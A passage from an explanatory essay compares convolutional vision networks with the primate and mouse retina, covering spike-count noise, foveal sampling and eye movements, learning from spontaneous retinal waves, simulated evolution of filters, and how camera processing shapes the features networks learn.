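The numbers in a network are far more precise than the signals of a nerve cell. A cell that fires between 0 and 10 spikes in response to a flash can signal at most 11 levels by its spike count, or about 3.5 bits, and random variation reduces this further. A 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values. A network can therefore store detail in differences so small that a retina's noise would hide them. The corrected features of Liu and colleagues stored detail this way, and modest noise destroyed much of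 it.

How much of a picture can be recovered thus depends on the precision of the activity. Reconstructing a picture from exact network activity is more like reading the optic nerve without noise, which no brain could do. For a closer comparison, researchers would have to add noise to the network's activity before decoding it, as Onoo and colleagues did for inversion.

In the simplest model of random spiking, the variance of a spike count equals its average, but in real ganglion cells the variance grows more slowly than the average at high firing rates. The output of McIntosh and colleagues' network showed a similar pattern when they injected noise during training, but not when they added it only after training.

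Noise and limits on energy use can also shape the filters, depending on the task. In 2011, Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli found that a model that had to preserve noisy images at a low firing rate developed centre-surround filters, while the same model without noise developed edge detectors. Lindsey and colleagues tried to reproduce this in their classifier by adding noise to the images and penalising activity in the retina part. Without a narrow layer, its filters stayed oriented at every level of noise and penalty at which the network could still do its task.

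### The fovea and eye movements

A primate sees fine detail only near the fovea and moves its eyes to inspect the rest of a scene, whereas an ordinary convolutional network or vision transformer samples the whole image evenly. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) suggests that convolutional networks may nevertheless develop a kind of fovea, because the middle of a unit's receptive field affects its response much more than the edges do. This resemblance applies only to single units, because a layer has such a unit at every position and so the layer has no favoured centre.

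A single glance loses detail in the periphery that a network would receive at full resolution, but the brain can recover some of it with the next glance. A fair comparison of whether each preserves the picture would therefore give the network a series of glances or judge the retina by everything it sends over several seconds.

Eye movements also complicate the theory that ganglion cells remove repetition from their signals. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025) presented retinas with natural scenes that moved as they would with each species' own gaze shifts. These movements could make ganglion cells fire together, within a type and across types. Such repetition is a problem for simple efficient coding because it wastes capacity, but it doesn't mean that the picture is lost, and it can make the signal more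 resistant to noise.

### Evolution, spontaneous activity and training

Evolution shaped the retina's circuit, not training to name objects. Parts of the visual system also organise themselves before an animal first opens its eyes, when spontaneous waves of activity spread across the retina and help its axons connect to the right places in the brain.

In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023) tested what a network can learn from such waves. They trained a ResNet-18 on about 60,000 frames recorded from four developing mouse retinas. The training objective was to give similar outputs for consecutive frames and different outputs for frames from separate waves. They then froze the network and trained only a linear layer on photographs.

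The pre-trained network was considerably better than one with random weights at recognising a photograph that had been shifted horizontally or vertically, but only slightly better at classifying objects. Shuffling the pixels within each frame reduced the benefit for shifted photographs, and shuffling the order of the frames made the network worse than the random one. Waves move across the retina, so a network that treats consecutive frames alike learns to ignore small changes of position. Some invariance can therefore develop without pictures or labels.

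Evolution can lead to more than one kind of filter. *Modeling the Evolution of Retina Neural Network* (2020) simulates the evolution of small retinas. Some of the best retinas had centre-surround cells, and others had cells with more complex tuning. All of the best retinas had cells that responded to clearly different places, which made it easier for the simulated brain to learn.

How a system acquires its early filters seems to matter little here, because evolution, efficient coding and training on photographs can all produce filters with similar shapes. The goal matters more for later stages. A classifier can ignore any detail that doesn't help with its labels, while an animal's retina has to serve many tasks at once, including finding food, avoiding predators and steering.

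### Photographs that a camera has processed

A vision network usually receives an image file that a camera has already processed, whereas a retina receives light. Most colour cameras measure only red, green or blue at each point of the sensor and estimate the other two values from neighbouring points. The camera also sets the exposure, corrects for the colour of the lighting and compresses the range of brightness. Many cameras sharpen the picture by subtracting a blurred version of it, which is a centre-surround operation. JPEG compression then discards some fine detail, usually more in colour than in brightness.

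Several of the camera's processing steps resemble what the retina does. Automatic exposure works much like the retina's adaptation to light, and sharpening has an effect similar to that of a receptive field's surround. The network's first layer therefore has less of this processing to do. Training the same network once on raw sensor values and once on finished photographs would show how much the camera's processing affects the filters it learns.

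A vision network's input is a file made by a camera, so a perfect reconstruction from the network's features would restore that file, including the camera's sharpening and compression errors. Ramos and colleagues found traces of these in features. By contrast, Lettvin and colleagues compared the frog's nerve signal with the light itself.

### The stage that the first layer resembles

The first layer of an ordinary convolutional classifier, such as AlexNet, corresponds most closely to the simple cells of V1, while V1 as a whole corresponds to more than one layer. In Lindsey's networks, most units in the first layer after the narrow one behaved like simple cells, and most units in the second behaved like complex cells. Pogoncheff and colleagues compared several stages of an unmodified ResNet50 with macaque V1 and found that the best match was an early stage made up of several convolutions.

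The match is weaker for other designs. The centre-surround kernels of depthwise networks appear too late in the network to count as a retina, and the units of a transformer's patch embedding don't correspond to any particular type of cell. In all these systems, the closest counterpart to the retina's adjustment of brightness and contrast happens in the camera, before the image reaches the first layer.
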